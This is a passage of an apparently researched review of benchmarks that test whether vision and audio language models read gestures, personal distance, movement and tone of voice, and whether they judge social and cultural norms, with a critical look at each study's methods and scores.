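Yerukola and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards the United States. Llama-3.2-11b-Vision, for example, was right about 65% of gestures in American contexts and 48.3% elsewhere. The image generator DALL-E 3 refused to draw 27% to 41% of gestures that offend Americans, but only 8% to 16% of those that offend people in other countries. (A refusal also depends on the filters that a company puts around its model, so these figures say less about what DALL-E 3 had learned.)

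GPT-4o fits this pattern less well. For gestures that are harmless in the United States but offensive in another country, it was right about the other country 86.7% of the time but right about the United States only 30% of the time. It apparently called most of these gestures offensive everywhere.

Accuracy also varied among the 18 regions in the dataset. Llama-3.2-11b-Vision and GPT-4o were most accurate for Central America, Northern Europe and Western Africa, and were especially likely to label gestures offensive in the Caribbean, Eastern Europe, South-eastern Asia and Western Asia. Each region has an average of 16 pairs, so a few unusual gestures could easily change this ranking.

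The definition of "offensive" makes some of the errors look worse than they are. The judges had to consider whether a gesture might offend older people or a minority, or had ever done so. The researchers counted a pair as offensive if at least three judges called it rude or worse, or if one called it hateful. The "OK" sign counts as offensive in the United States because one of the five judges called it hateful, as a coded white supremacist symbol, though the other four considered it inoffensive. A model that told an American the sign was fine would be marked wrong. The researchers got similar results when they required all five judges to agree, so the over-flagging is real. But the labels record a risk that somebody will take offence rather than an expectation that a group shares.

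In the most revealing test, the researchers took ten gestures that have a harmless meaning in the United States and asked, for example, whether someone could use crossed fingers to wish a person luck in Vietnam, where the gesture can be obscene. GPT-4o had flagged too many gestures when asked directly about offence, but here it approved of the offensive gesture 82.8% of the time. It had evidently learned some connection between these gestures and offence but did not use it unless the question mentioned offence. A robot will rarely get that prompt, because people are unlikely to ask it whether waving them aside is rude.

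### Where people stand and how they move

A robot also has to keep track of where people are and where they are going. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,968 multiple-choice questions about 60 scenes, each 2.5 seconds long, from recordings of robots that human operators had steered politely through crowds on a university campus. The questions cover where people were, how they moved, and whether and how they and the robot affected each other, for instance whether the robot was giving way to someone.

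At least five people answered the questions about each scene, and a model's score on each question was the share of those people who gave the same answer as the model. If the model answered that the robot was giving way, and three out of five people did too, the model scored 0.6. The table gives the average scores.

| Source of the answers | All questions | Position | Movement | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
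| The most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| An average person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

OpenAI's o4-mini did slightly better than the average participant, so the benchmark doesn't show that it lacked an ability that ordinary people have. However, the participants were paid online volunteers, and some may have answered carelessly. As Munje and colleagues emphasise, every model did worse than the human consensus and the rules, but the top row is the highest possible score, which is below 1 only because people disagreed with one another.

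The rules used only the pedestrians' positions, with no information about faces or gaze, yet they beat the average person by the widest margin on the questions about interaction. Many of those questions may have depended mainly on geometry, such as whether someone was in the robot's way. If so, a good score on them is weak evidence that a model can read facial expressions.

Mistakes about position also seem to carry over into judgements about interaction. The models normally answered the simpler questions first and could refer back to those answers. Without this step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's interaction score fell from 0.47 to 0.35. In another experiment, better spatial information led to better answers about interaction. All of this evidence comes from one campus, and the models are from 2025 or earlier.

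In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (August 2026), Rudas and Kuzmenko sorted 1,243 still images from a robot's camera into four levels of risk, loosely following Hall's zones of personal distance. The highest level meant that someone was so close that the robot would hit them or make them uncomfortable unless it acted at once, and the lowest meant that there was no risk.

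The three small open models tested, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, scored between 0.21 and 0.24 on F1 averaged over the four levels, below the 0.25 that random answers would have scored. Extra training on 200 images made little difference. Qwen2.5-VL-3B recognised about 40% of the most dangerous scenes, while the other two recognised almost none. With a more detailed prompt and some of the extra training, Qwen reached 79%, but it also raised many false alarms and did badly on the other levels.

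The models also had to draw a box around the person who posed the risk. Their boxes were no more accurate when they got the danger level right than when they got it wrong, so a correct answer didn't indicate that the model had located the right person. A robot that learned from such answers might attribute one person's reaction to its distance from someone else.

This doesn't show how well the best current models perform, because Rudas and Kuzmenko tested no frontier model. They also set the labels by eye instead of measuring distances, and their definitions overlap somewhat, since "high" covers the close part of personal space, while "moderate" covers personal space and the close part of social space. A model's answer could therefore differ from the label on a borderline image and still be defensible.

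A robot doesn't need a language model to measure distance. The bin in the café measured it directly with a depth camera. The camera can't determine whether 80 centimetres is too close for a particular person in a particular place. The four danger levels don't test that judgement either, since they depend almost entirely on how near the person is.

### Friendly and hostile movement

Distance and direction don't capture how people move. Tohoku University's *Friend or Foe?* (2026), a press release about a conference paper, describes an experiment on whether people and a machine can tell friendly from hostile movement. Eighty performers from Japan and Taiwan imagined meeting an alien who knew no human language or culture, and showed it that they were friendly or hostile using only their bodies. Some bowed or opened their arms, and others pretended to throw things. Seventy-seven people from Japan,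 Taiwan and China judged the resulting 160 recordings.

Performers expressed hostility differently depending on their culture, even though their audience was an imagined alien. Taiwanese performers tended to use large, forceful movements that everyone understood. Japanese performers used smaller, more controlled ones, with about a tenth of the motion energy. Japanese viewers recognised these smaller movements 76% of the time, compared with 69% for Taiwanese viewers and 65% for Chinese viewers.

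The machine was ST-GCN, a program that classifies movement from the positions of a person's joints. Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues trained the same kind of program on their tray robot, where it scored 0.49. Here, ST-GCN classified 69% of the recordings correctly, but it had trouble with different clips than the human viewers did. Its output correlated with the viewers' judgements at only 0.26, whereas the three groups of viewers correlated with one another at more than 0.79.

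The program tended to miss hostility that involved little movement. When someone stands still with their arms tightly crossed and their body turned slightly away, people immediately know to keep their distance, but the program registers almost no motion and treats the person as harmless. This would distort what a robot learned from people's reactions, because it would detect an angry wave but miss someone stiffening in silence. In an office, where most people are too polite to object openly, the robot might wrongly infer that hardly anyone minded its behaviour.

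Tohoku University says the gap arises because people infer the goal behind a movement, while the program only matches physical patterns. That is plausible, but the low correlation shows only that people and the program make different mistakes. The result also concerns a specialised classifier, and a vision-language model might recognise crossed arms from the many pictures and captions in its training data. The performers were acting, and real hostility may be harder to recognise.

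### From reading a cue to knowing a norm

A future model that passed all these tests could report that a man in the corridor stepped back, that the robot was 60 centimetres from him, and that he wanted it to leave. It might still be unable to determine whether the robot had done anything wrong, since people accept 60 centimetres in a full lift but probably not in an empty lobby. A researcher could test whether a model can apply the norm by keeping the distance and the step back the same and changing the place. A model that only reads the cue would give the same verdict in both places.

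This makes the problem with context in MIME harder to solve than it first appears. In MIME, the ideal model would ignore the living room and identify the action from the actor's arms. To judge whether the person was right to do it, the same model would have to take the room into account. Training a model to ignore backgrounds would help with the first task and could harm the second.

People can want a robot to leave without thinking it has broken a norm, just as they can prefer a certain distance without treating it as a norm. One café customer may look away from an approaching robot bin because they have no rubbish, while another may look away in the same manner because the bin interrupted a conversation. A system that predicts only whether people want it nearby would treat the two cases alike.

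A model can also know norms without being able to read gesture or distance. A language model that can't process images or video can still explain why it is rude to interrupt a conversation, because it learned the norm from text. A model that does badly on tests of gesture and distance may therefore know the norms but often fail to notice when one applies. EgoNormia, a benchmark in which models judge what someone in a video ought to do, tests perception and knowledge of norms together.

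## How well current models use tone of voice

Many voice systems would miss the sharpness of the "fine" in the corridor because their language model receives only a transcript from a speech recogniser. An audio language model processes the recording itself, so it might detect the tone.

Most audio language models begin with an encoder, which turns short slices of sound into lists of numbers. Developers have often trained the encoder to transcribe speech, a task that requires little information beyond the words. A projector then converts the lists into the format that the language model uses for text, and the language model processes them together with the user's question. Some models, such as Google's Gemma-4 12B, have no encoder and project slices of the sound wave directly into the language model. In either case, the language model has usually learned from text before sound, so it may still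 rely mostly on words.

### Where tone can get lost

If a model reports that the person who said "fine" was content, the mistake could have happened at any of three stages, which Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, set out to tell apart:

- **Not perceived.** The encoder or projector drops the sharpness, so the language model gets much the same input as it would for a friendly "fine".
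- **Misinterpreted.** The sharpness reaches the language model, which represents it as something else, such as excitement.
- **Represented but not used.** The language model represents the speaker as irritated, but still answers "content" because "fine" is a word of consent.

The same wrong answer can have different causes, which need different remedies. A better encoder would help only if the model had failed to perceive the tone.

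### When the words disagree with the voice

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, LISTEN, that tests whether models judge emotion by the words or by the voice. In some recordings, actors say neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in various emotional tones. In others, the words match the tone or contradict it, as in sarcasm. Others contain only sounds such as laughs and sighs. The models had to pick the speaker's emotion from a list.

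The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best overall, and for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The second column shows the score for always choosing the most common emotion.

| Words | Most common emotion | Gemini, recording | Gemini, recording and transcript | Qwen, recording | Qwen, recording and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16.9% | 34.9% | 41.7% | 34.0% | 19.8% |
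| Match the tone | 26.5% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 36.6% | 38.6% |
| Contradict the tone | 39.0% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| None | 32.6% | 15.7% | – | 22.7% | – |

Models aren't told in advance which emotion is most common, so Chen and colleagues also calculated what each model would score if it assigned its same mix of answers to the clips at random. For each emotion, they multiplied the share of the model's answers that named it by the share of clips that expressed it, then added up the results. For Gemini on the recordings with neutral words, this gives 12.8%. Gemini actually scored 34.9%, so it got some information from the tone.

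Qwen's scores in the top row are the clearest sign that text can override tone. Its accuracy fell from 34.0% with the recording alone to 19.8% with the same recording and a transcript of the neutral words.

Chen and colleagues conclude that current models "transcribe" more than they "listen". But scores were also low when words and tone agreed, so some of the difficulty must come from the task. Models had to choose between overlapping labels such as anger and frustration, and researchers dispute how reliably anyone can read an emotion from its expression. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also well over a year old.

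*Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) made the conflict more blatant. In its benchmark, VoxParadox, synthetic speakers make false claims about their own voices. For example, a speaker might sound sad while claiming to be happy. The model has to answer according to the voice. The 2,000 clips cover ten attributes, including emotion, intonation, age and the number of speakers.

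On average, the twelve models tested gave the right answer 15.33% of the time and the answer suggested by the words 64.34% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio gave the answer suggested by the words 81.55% of the time. Pang and colleagues then played the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves features such as pitch and volume. The accuracy of Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from Nvidia, rose from 17.40% to 38.80%. Evidently the model could use the sound to some extent, but the words had been leading it to wrong answers.

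People seldom make false announcements about their own voices, so these scores are weak evidence of how often a model would make mistakes in an office. The averages also hide large differences between models. On emotion alone, GPT-4o Audio scored 0%, while the open model Kimi-Audio scored 79%.

### What a model represents but does not use

Peng and Nuchged examined the internals of four open models to find the stage at which information about tone was lost. They used recordings in which the same speaker says the same or nearly the same words in different ways, either as a question and a statement or with different emotions, so a model has to use tone to tell them apart. Three collections of recordings gave twelve combinations of model and contrast, but one model had trained on one of the collections, which left eleven.

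Probes tested whether tone survived the encoder and projector. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a feature, such as emotion, from the numbers inside a model without changing the model. In three of the models, information about both intonation and emotion reached the language model. The fourth, Microsoft's Phi-4, kept intonation but largely lost emotion before that point.

They then used the logit lens to examine how the language model processed tone. A language model processes its input in many layers, and normally only the last layer feeds the step that chooses a word. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer. If the word "question" then tends to score higher for recordings of questions than for recordings of statements, the model has represented the difference.

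Peng and Nuchged measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen question scores higher than a randomly chosen statement, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They did the same for emotions. The figure was between 0.81 and 1.00 in eight of the eleven combinations, so the right category could be decoded from inside the model.

The models' answers lagged behind. Peng and Nuchged compared how often a model recognised the right category from the recording, from a bare transcript, and from a transcript with a written note about the tone. They calculated

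recovery = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript).

Suppose a model recognises 20% of questions from the transcript, 80% when the note is added and 40% from the recording. The recording has then raised its score by 20 percentage points, a third of the 60 that the note added. The actual figures follow.

| Model | Question or statement | Emotion (CREMA-D recordings) | Emotion (VESUS recordings) |
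|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24%, weakly represented |
| Phi-4 | 31% | 23%, not perceived | 16%, not perceived |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 0% | Left out | 59% |

In seven of the eight combinations of model and collection where the category could be decoded, the model scored well below its score with the note. The exception was Audio Flamingo 3, which came close on one collection. DeSTA2.5 was the oddest case, because its internal states separated questions from statements perfectly, but without the note it always answered "statement".

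Information that researchers can decode from a model may not affect its answers, so Peng and Nuchged also altered the models' internal states. They averaged the states for angry recordings, subtracted the average for neutral ones, and added the difference to the model's state just before it answered. They did the same for the other pairs, such as happy and sad. In another experiment, they copied the state from one recording into the model as it processed a matched recording with the opposite tone. Both interventions moved the answers in the expected direction in every combination they tested. With a large enough addition, Qwen2.5-Omni recognised all of the angry CREMA-D recordings, up from 36.6%.

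However, strong pushes also led models to misclassify some recordings from the opposite category. The experiments therefore show that these internal states can influence the answer, but they don't provide a way to make a model more accurate. The evidence is also weaker for intonation than for emotion, because in three of the models the probes could extract less than half of the information needed to tell questions from statements.

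*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) reports tests of two techniques meant to strengthen the audio signal inside models without training them. No setting restored answers based on the sound. But one of the techniques also failed on the kind of task other researchers had designed it for, so these results are weak evidence about why models neglect tone.

### How much the recording adds to the words

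Benchmark scores can make a model seem better at using tone than it is. If someone says "I am so happy" in a happy voice, a model can get the emotion right from the words. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, therefore measured how much models gain from the sound itself. They gave 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro 13,707 questions from six existing benchmarks, and sorted most of the tasks into three classes:

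- **Lexical tasks**, which a transcript is usually enough to answer.
- **Attribute tasks**, which concern the recording as a whole, such as the speaker's emotion or age.
- **Structure tasks**, which concern patterns within the recording, such as which word the speaker stressed or whether the pitch rose.

They defined two recording gains:

S = O − T

H = AO − A

O is the model's accuracy with the original recording, and T is its accuracy when a synthetic voice reads the transcript instead. A is its accuracy with the written transcript alone, and AO is its accuracy with both the transcript and the recording. S therefore measures how much accuracy a model loses when a synthetic voice says the same words, and H measures how much it gains when it gets the recording as well as the transcript.

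Replacing the original recordings of speakers with synthetic readings lowered Gemini's score on structure tasks from 75.4% to 49.0%, a difference (S) of 26.4 points. It lowered the open models' average score from 33.5% to 30.4%, an S of only 3.1 points.

| | Open models: O | S | H | Gemini 3.1 Pro: O | S | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute tasks | 46.7% | 9.8 | 8.0 | 75.3% | 27.7 | 23.8 |
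| Structure tasks | 33.5% | 3.1 | 2.7 | 75.4% | 26.4 | 22.6 |

Gemini led the open models by 41.9 points on structure tasks. The difference in S accounts for 23.3 of those points. The other 18.6 are Gemini's lead with the synthetic readings, when none of the models heard the original voice. On lexical tasks, S and H were close to zero for everyone, as expected if they measure what sound adds to words.

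Both gains measure more than tone. S also reflects other differences between natural and synthetic speech, including background noise, while H depends partly on how well a model combines text with sound. Both also rely on the same automatic transcripts. But the two gains give similar results despite their different flaws, so the gap between Gemini and the open models is probably real.

Tone of voice matters more in some conversations than in others. For *GlobeAudio*, Tan and Zhang (2026) had native speakers write 5,637 questions about natural speech from YouTube in six languages or varieties, and asked them to favour questions that depended on the sound or on cultural knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.68% correctly from the audio and 72.04% from an automatic transcript, so it could answer most of even these questions from the words alone. Some of the difference may come from transcription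 errors, since it was larger for Bengali than for English.

### Training models to use tone

Peng and colleagues also ran probes on two of the open models and found the same pattern as in the earlier study. In Gemma-4 12B, a probe identified the higher-pitched of two passages 97.9% of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the researchers trained it for this one task and gave it the start and end points of each passage.

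In both models, several kinds of acoustic information became harder to decode over a particular range of layers. The researchers therefore trained small sets of additional weights in those layers and left the original models unchanged. For training, they used 219 hours of recordings with questions about features such as stress, pitch and emotion.

Training like this can make a model worse at understanding what people say. To prevent that, the researchers added 16,000 questions, mostly about the content of speech, on which the trained model had to stay close to the original. The training minimised

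L = L_CE + 16 × KL(p_base ‖ p_θ).

L_CE is the penalty for wrong answers to the questions about sound. KL measures how far the trained model's next-word probabilities, p_θ, have moved from the original model's, p_base.

| Accuracy | Gemma-4 12B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute tasks | 34.7% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 69.5% |
| Structure tasks | 35.4% → 66.2% | 34.0% → 78.4% |
| Lexical tasks | 78.3% → 79.1% | 83.4% → 83.7% |

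Performance on attribute and structure tasks improved by 12.8 to 44.4 points, and Qwen, with 7 billion parameters, overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro on structure tasks. Most of the improvement came with a larger S, so the models were getting more from the original voice. Without the 16,000 extra questions, accuracy on lexical tasks fell by 10.5 points in Gemma and 5.6 in Qwen.

The training questions had the same format as many of the test questions, although the recordings were different, so the models may partly have learned how to take the test. Results for unfamiliar formats are mixed. On questions about what a speaker meant by stressing a particular word, Gemma improved from 50.0% to 72.7% and Qwen from 47.3% to 64.5%. The training helped least with tone in conversation, which a robot in an office would need to understand. On seven tests of emotion or sarcasm in conversation, Qwen gained 4.3 points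 on average but Gemma lost 4.1.

Pang and colleagues also got large improvements with a different method. They gave the language model access to several layers of the encoder instead of only the last, weighted those layers according to the question, and trained the model to prefer answers that the sound supported. Audio Flamingo 3's score on VoxParadox rose from 17.40% to 65.20%, although they had used no clips from that benchmark in training.

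Several open models already contain information about tone of voice, and fairly modest training gets more of it into their answers, so their weakness doesn't look like a limit in principle on what a language model can learn from sound. However, that training uses labelled recordings, not a robot learning from people who react to it, so the results support the use of audio more than they support embodied learning.

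### Acting on what the voice conveys

A robot also has to take a speaker's tone into account without being asked about it. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026) describes an experiment in which an emergency caller cried while insisting that everything was fine, and OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 ended the call. The systems in the experiment could mostly recognise distress or sarcasm when asked, but they didn't act on it unprompted.

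Mangla (2026) tested this much more widely in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*. His benchmark, VoxParity, has 183 scenarios in which a caller's words stay the same but the sound changes what the voice agent should do. In one, a customer tells a debt collector, "I can do forty dollars today. That's everything I have until Friday." The agent should take the payment if the customer is calm, but start a hardship review if the customer is sobbing.

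Mangla tested 23 systems on calls, once from the audio and once from a transcript, and compared each system's change in score with that of a pipeline whose language model only ever read text. Eleven systems gained significantly more from the audio than the pipeline did, almost entirely in scenarios where the instructions specified how to respond to the sound. When the caller's emotion mattered, the four best systems beat the pipeline by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the instructions included a rule for responding to it, but had no detectable advantage if they didn't. An office robot will usually lack such a rule, because people rarely explain their norms to it beforehand.

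The caller's emotion also affected how the four best systems responded. When they had recognised panic, grief or another kind of acute alarm, they went ahead with the routine request only 6% of the time, compared with 52% when they had recognised a quieter state such as confusion, resignation or sarcasm. A robot using such a system would learn mainly from people who express their feelings strongly, as would one using the movement classifier that missed quiet hostility.

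Mangla also gave some models a written description of the caller's voice. A text-only model with this description scored 0.76, while no system that had to rely on the audio scored above 0.57. For the information claim, this suggests that text can convey much of what tone does once somebody has written it down. But the descriptions came from the instructions used to generate the voices, so they were probably more accurate than anything a listener would write.

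VoxParity is a preprint by one independent researcher, and most of its voices are synthetic. For 247 of the 309 scored clips, a Gemini model rather than a person checked that the voice conveyed the intended cue. This model agreed with human listeners on only a third of the clips that both judged. Some of the actions scored as correct are debatable. For example, a customer who sobs while offering forty dollars may still want the agent to take the money.

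The scenarios draw on existing rules and practices in banking, healthcare and other sectors. They test whether a system applies a norm, not whether it can work out from someone's tone that a norm exists. None of the studies in this section tests whether a model can infer from tone that somebody disapproves of what it did, that a remark was impolite or that someone broke a norm. Peng and colleagues list the 92 tasks they took from the six benchmarks, and the closest are about sarcasm and positive or negative sentiment.

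As with distance, a test of this would have to keep the cue the same and change the situation. A person could say the same sharp "fine" after the robot drives through their conversation or after a colleague asks them to work on Saturday, but it is about the robot only in the first case.

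## How well current models judge norms from what they see

A model can identify a cue correctly but fail to detect whether anyone broke a norm, so several research teams have started testing models' judgements as well as their descriptions. They ask which action would be appropriate, whether local custom allows what someone is doing, or whether a bystander is punishing a violation.

### Choosing what to do next

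*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos from wearable cameras. For each question, a model gets a short clip from the wearer's point of view and four possible next actions, plus the option "none". It has to choose the most appropriate action, then the best justification for it, and finally mark every action that would at least be sensible.

In one clip, the wearer's hiking partner is stuck in the mud. The wearer could step straight in, move away, or get to dry ground first. The norm of helping a companion conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance, and the correct answer, getting to dry ground first, takes account of both. The questions cover seven kinds of norm: safety, privacy, personal distance, politeness, cooperation, coordination (such as adjusting one's movements in advance to stay out of the way) and communication (making clear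 what one is about to do).

The wrong answers are harder to rule out than in most multiple-choice tests, because each would be right in a different situation. GPT-4o wrote the right action for the scene in the clip, then changed the scene in three ways and wrote the right action for each new version. Rezaei and colleagues gave it the example of someone walking a dog beside a road, who should keep the dog on a leash. If the walker were blind and the dog were a guide dog, the walker should follow the dog, and if it were a tiny dog in a muddy field, the walker should carry it. A model therefore has to identify the situation in the clip to choose correctly. The researchers also removed questions that a model could answer without the video, and had two people check each remaining question.

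The best model tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the justification right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Always choosing the option at the same position in the list would score 25.3%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

People's score of 92.4% partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if two people agreed on the best answer or the researchers could settle the disagreement, so the score doesn't mean that people agree this often about how to behave. The people who checked the answers all lived in the United States. The models got no sound, so they would have missed the sharp "fine" in the corridor.

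Rezaei and colleagues then tried giving GPT-4o precedents. They stored half of the questions, and for each new clip a program found the five stored scenes with the most similar written descriptions and added the correct actions for those scenes to the prompt. GPT-4o's score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%, whereas five randomly chosen precedents raised it only to 41.3%.

However, most of the improvement in choosing the action also appeared with random precedents. GPT-4o chose the right action 44.9% of the time without precedents, 51.0% with random ones and 54.5% with similar ones. Part of the gain may have come from the precedents showing GPT-4o what sort of answer the test counts as correct. The researchers divided the collection by question, and many videos supplied more than one question, so some of the "similar" scenes may have come from the same video as the scene being tested.

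The EgoNormia paper also includes 11 questions about footage from a robot. GPT-4o answered 1 correctly without the precedents and 5 with them, while people got 8. Eleven questions are too few to tell how well the method works on robots. Still, a robot could use it to look up what happened in similar past situations. The stored answers would then have to come from people's reactions to the robot, whereas in EgoNormia they came from paid annotators.

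### Changing one detail of the scene

A stricter test changes one detail of a scene and checks whether the model's judgement changes with it. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada et al., 2026) does this for customs in 16 countries. In one pair of images, a guest at a celebration in Japan gives a plate decorated with koi, with four fish in one image and three in the other. The plate with four fish is offensive because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", while the plate with three has no particular meaning.

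The benchmark has 3,272 such pairs. A model gets one image at a time, with the name of the country, and must classify the behaviour as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral. It gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both images correctly. The best of the 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, got 25.3% of pairs right. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 23.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 22.7%.

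These scores are low, but so is the score for guessing. With three equally likely answers per image, a model would get both right by luck in

1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or 11.1% of pairs.

A model could do better by guessing more cleverly. In 63.7% of pairs, one image is meaningful and the other neutral. If a model chose between those two labels by tossing a coin and never answered "inappropriate", it would get

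0.637 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 15.9% of pairs right.

Twelve of the 21 models scored lower than that. A model that always gave the same answer would score zero, because the two images in a pair always have different labels. This is why some models do reasonably well on single images and badly on pairs.

Yerukola and colleagues don't report a score for people. The labels come from 212 people in the countries concerned. Three people judged each pair, and a label needed only a majority. If a typical local person agreed with the majority on 85% of single images, and the disagreements were independent, that person would get both images right in only about 72% of pairs. The real figure could be higher or lower, but it is probably well below 100%. The annotators also had an advantage over the models because they judged the two images of a pair together. For example, the number of fish on a plate is easier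 to recognise as important when the other plate has a different number.

Most models did worst on the customs of Kenya and India, where 17 of the 21 scored below their own average. The researchers interpret this as a weakness in judging cultures of the Global South, which fits their earlier finding that models favour American readings of gestures. But 15 of the 21 models also scored below their average on the United States, and most did comparatively well on Egypt, Brazil and Argentina. The American result is based on only 92 pairs, so it may be unreliable.

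Image generators made most of the pictures. Only 7.2% of the pairs use real photographs, and models did worse on these. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 0.58 for fully generated images but 0.37 for photographs. The researchers suggest that photographs are more varied and cluttered. That can't fully explain the gap, because a similar one remained when Gemini got only written descriptions (0.70 for the generated images and 0.51 for the photographs). The descriptions may fit the photographs less well, since the researchers used them as search terms to find existing pictures.

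Training helped somewhat. The team generated 64,000 more images of other customs, each with an explanation of what it shows and why that matters, and trained two small Qwen models on them.

| Share of pairs right | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 14.9% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 19.6% | 26.7% |

Both models overtook Gemini 3 Flash. The smaller one improved most on India, Indonesia, Vietnam and sub-Saharan Africa, but got worse on Argentina. Some of the improvement may have come from better guessing, since the smaller model started below the 15.9% expected from random guessing, and the most successful training set contained mostly meaningful and neutral images, as the test does. But its F1 for recognising inappropriate behaviour also rose from 0.12 to 0.30, so it probably learned something about customs too.

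### Recognising praise and punishment

Neither benchmark checks whether a model can recognise a sanction, which a robot would have to do in order to learn from people's reactions. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested this at the University of Otago in New Zealand. They used five familiar norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering one's seat to elderly people. For each norm there were six stories, in which someone

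- keeps to the norm and nobody comments;
- keeps to it and gets praise;
- breaks it and nobody comments;
- breaks it and gets gentle advice;
- breaks it and gets a scolding;
- breaks it and gets a scolding from a bystander, who also punishes other bystanders for letting it pass.

The last story is about a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. GPT-4o wrote the 30 stories and turned each into a four-panel comic strip. Five models answered eight questions about each version, such as what the norm was, whether anyone broke it and whether anyone scolded the person who did.

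On average, the models answered 95.3% of the questions correctly for the written stories and 83.6% for the comic strips. GPT-4o did best on both, with 98.75% and 92.5%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92% and 76.7%. The models had the most trouble with the metanorm stories, where the median accuracy was 75%. They often failed to recognise that one bystander was punishing another for doing nothing.

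These percentages overstate how well the models judge norms. Six of the eight questions need only a yes or no, and across the six kinds of story the right answer is "no" in 25 of 36 cases, so a model that always answered "no" would get 69% of them right. The sample is also small and easy, with thirty stories about five norms that nearly everyone knows, and none of the five models is recent. Two authors chose the correct answers. Outside evaluators checked those answers for two of the five norms and agreed with at least 95.8% of them.

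The difference between text and pictures is probably also due to the text stating what gestures mean. In one story, a man watches a woman drop her cup into a bin and "offers a meaningful gesture of praise". That sentence identifies the gesture as praise, whereas a model shown the comic strip has to recognise from a drawing that the man is praising her and not just waving. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that models had difficulty identifying praise in the pictures. A few strips could also be read as a different story about a different norm.

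A robot learning from people's reactions in an office would get input closer to the comic strip than to the written story, and those people would usually react less visibly than characters in a comic.

### Pictures and descriptions

The comic strip results suggest that models do better with words than with pictures. EgoNormia and NormViz both tested models with images and with written descriptions in their place, but got opposite results.

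| Test | Model | With images | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoNormia | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.3% | 30.7% |
| EgoNormia | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 42.7% | 37.5% |
| EgoNormia | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.7% | 14.7% |
| EgoNormia | GPT-4o | 39.8% | 21.0% |
| EgoNormia | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.0% | 23.9% |
| EgoNormia | InternVL 2.5 | 15.1% | 32.7% |
| NormViz | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 40.8% |
| NormViz | GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 45.3% |
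| NormViz | Qwen3-VL 8B | 19.6% | 40.2% |
| NormViz | GPT-4o | 16.3% | 37.2% |

GPT-4o did nearly twice as well with images as with descriptions on EgoNormia, but less than half as well with images on NormViz. Since the same model was used in both tests, the difference must come mainly from the tests rather than the models.

In EgoNormia, Gemini 1.5 Flash described each video in about 200 words, with notes on the action in every third frame. Its instructions did not include the possible answers, so it may have left out the detail that would decide the question. In NormViz, the description usually came first, and an image generator worked from it. One description, "A pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice", states the detail that matters and hardly anything else, whereas a picture of the same scene also shows a table, a room and perhaps other dishes. The researchers call their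 comparison a generous upper bound for this kind of reason.

In NormViz, the 12 leading models judged an average of 32.4% of pairs correctly from the description alone, but only 27.5% when they were also given the image. Missing information can't explain this drop, and the image seems to have distracted them. Audio language models had the opposite problem, because a transcript of neutral words led them to ignore the speaker's tone.

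The quality of the descriptions explains only part of the EgoNormia result. The score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the weaker models in the study, fell from 41.7% to 14.7% when it had to answer from its own descriptions. But OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 41.5% using the same descriptions. They must have contained much of the necessary information, which the weaker models failed to use.

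Removing questions that models could answer without the video may have contributed. The remaining questions are ones on which a model's first guess tends to be wrong. Without any information about the scene, every model in the study scored below 25.3%, the score for always choosing the same position. A model with a vague description probably falls back on the same misleading guesses. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 2.5 points higher with its description than with no information. We can't tell how large this effect is without scores on the removed questions.

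The format of the images also affected scores a great deal. Rezaei and colleagues took one frame per second and arranged the frames in a grid, because this gave the highest scores. Given the original video instead, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 32.3%, barely more than the 30.7% it got from descriptions. InternVL 2.5, the one model that did better with descriptions, scored no higher with the grid than with no information about the scene, apparently because it couldn't use a grid at all.

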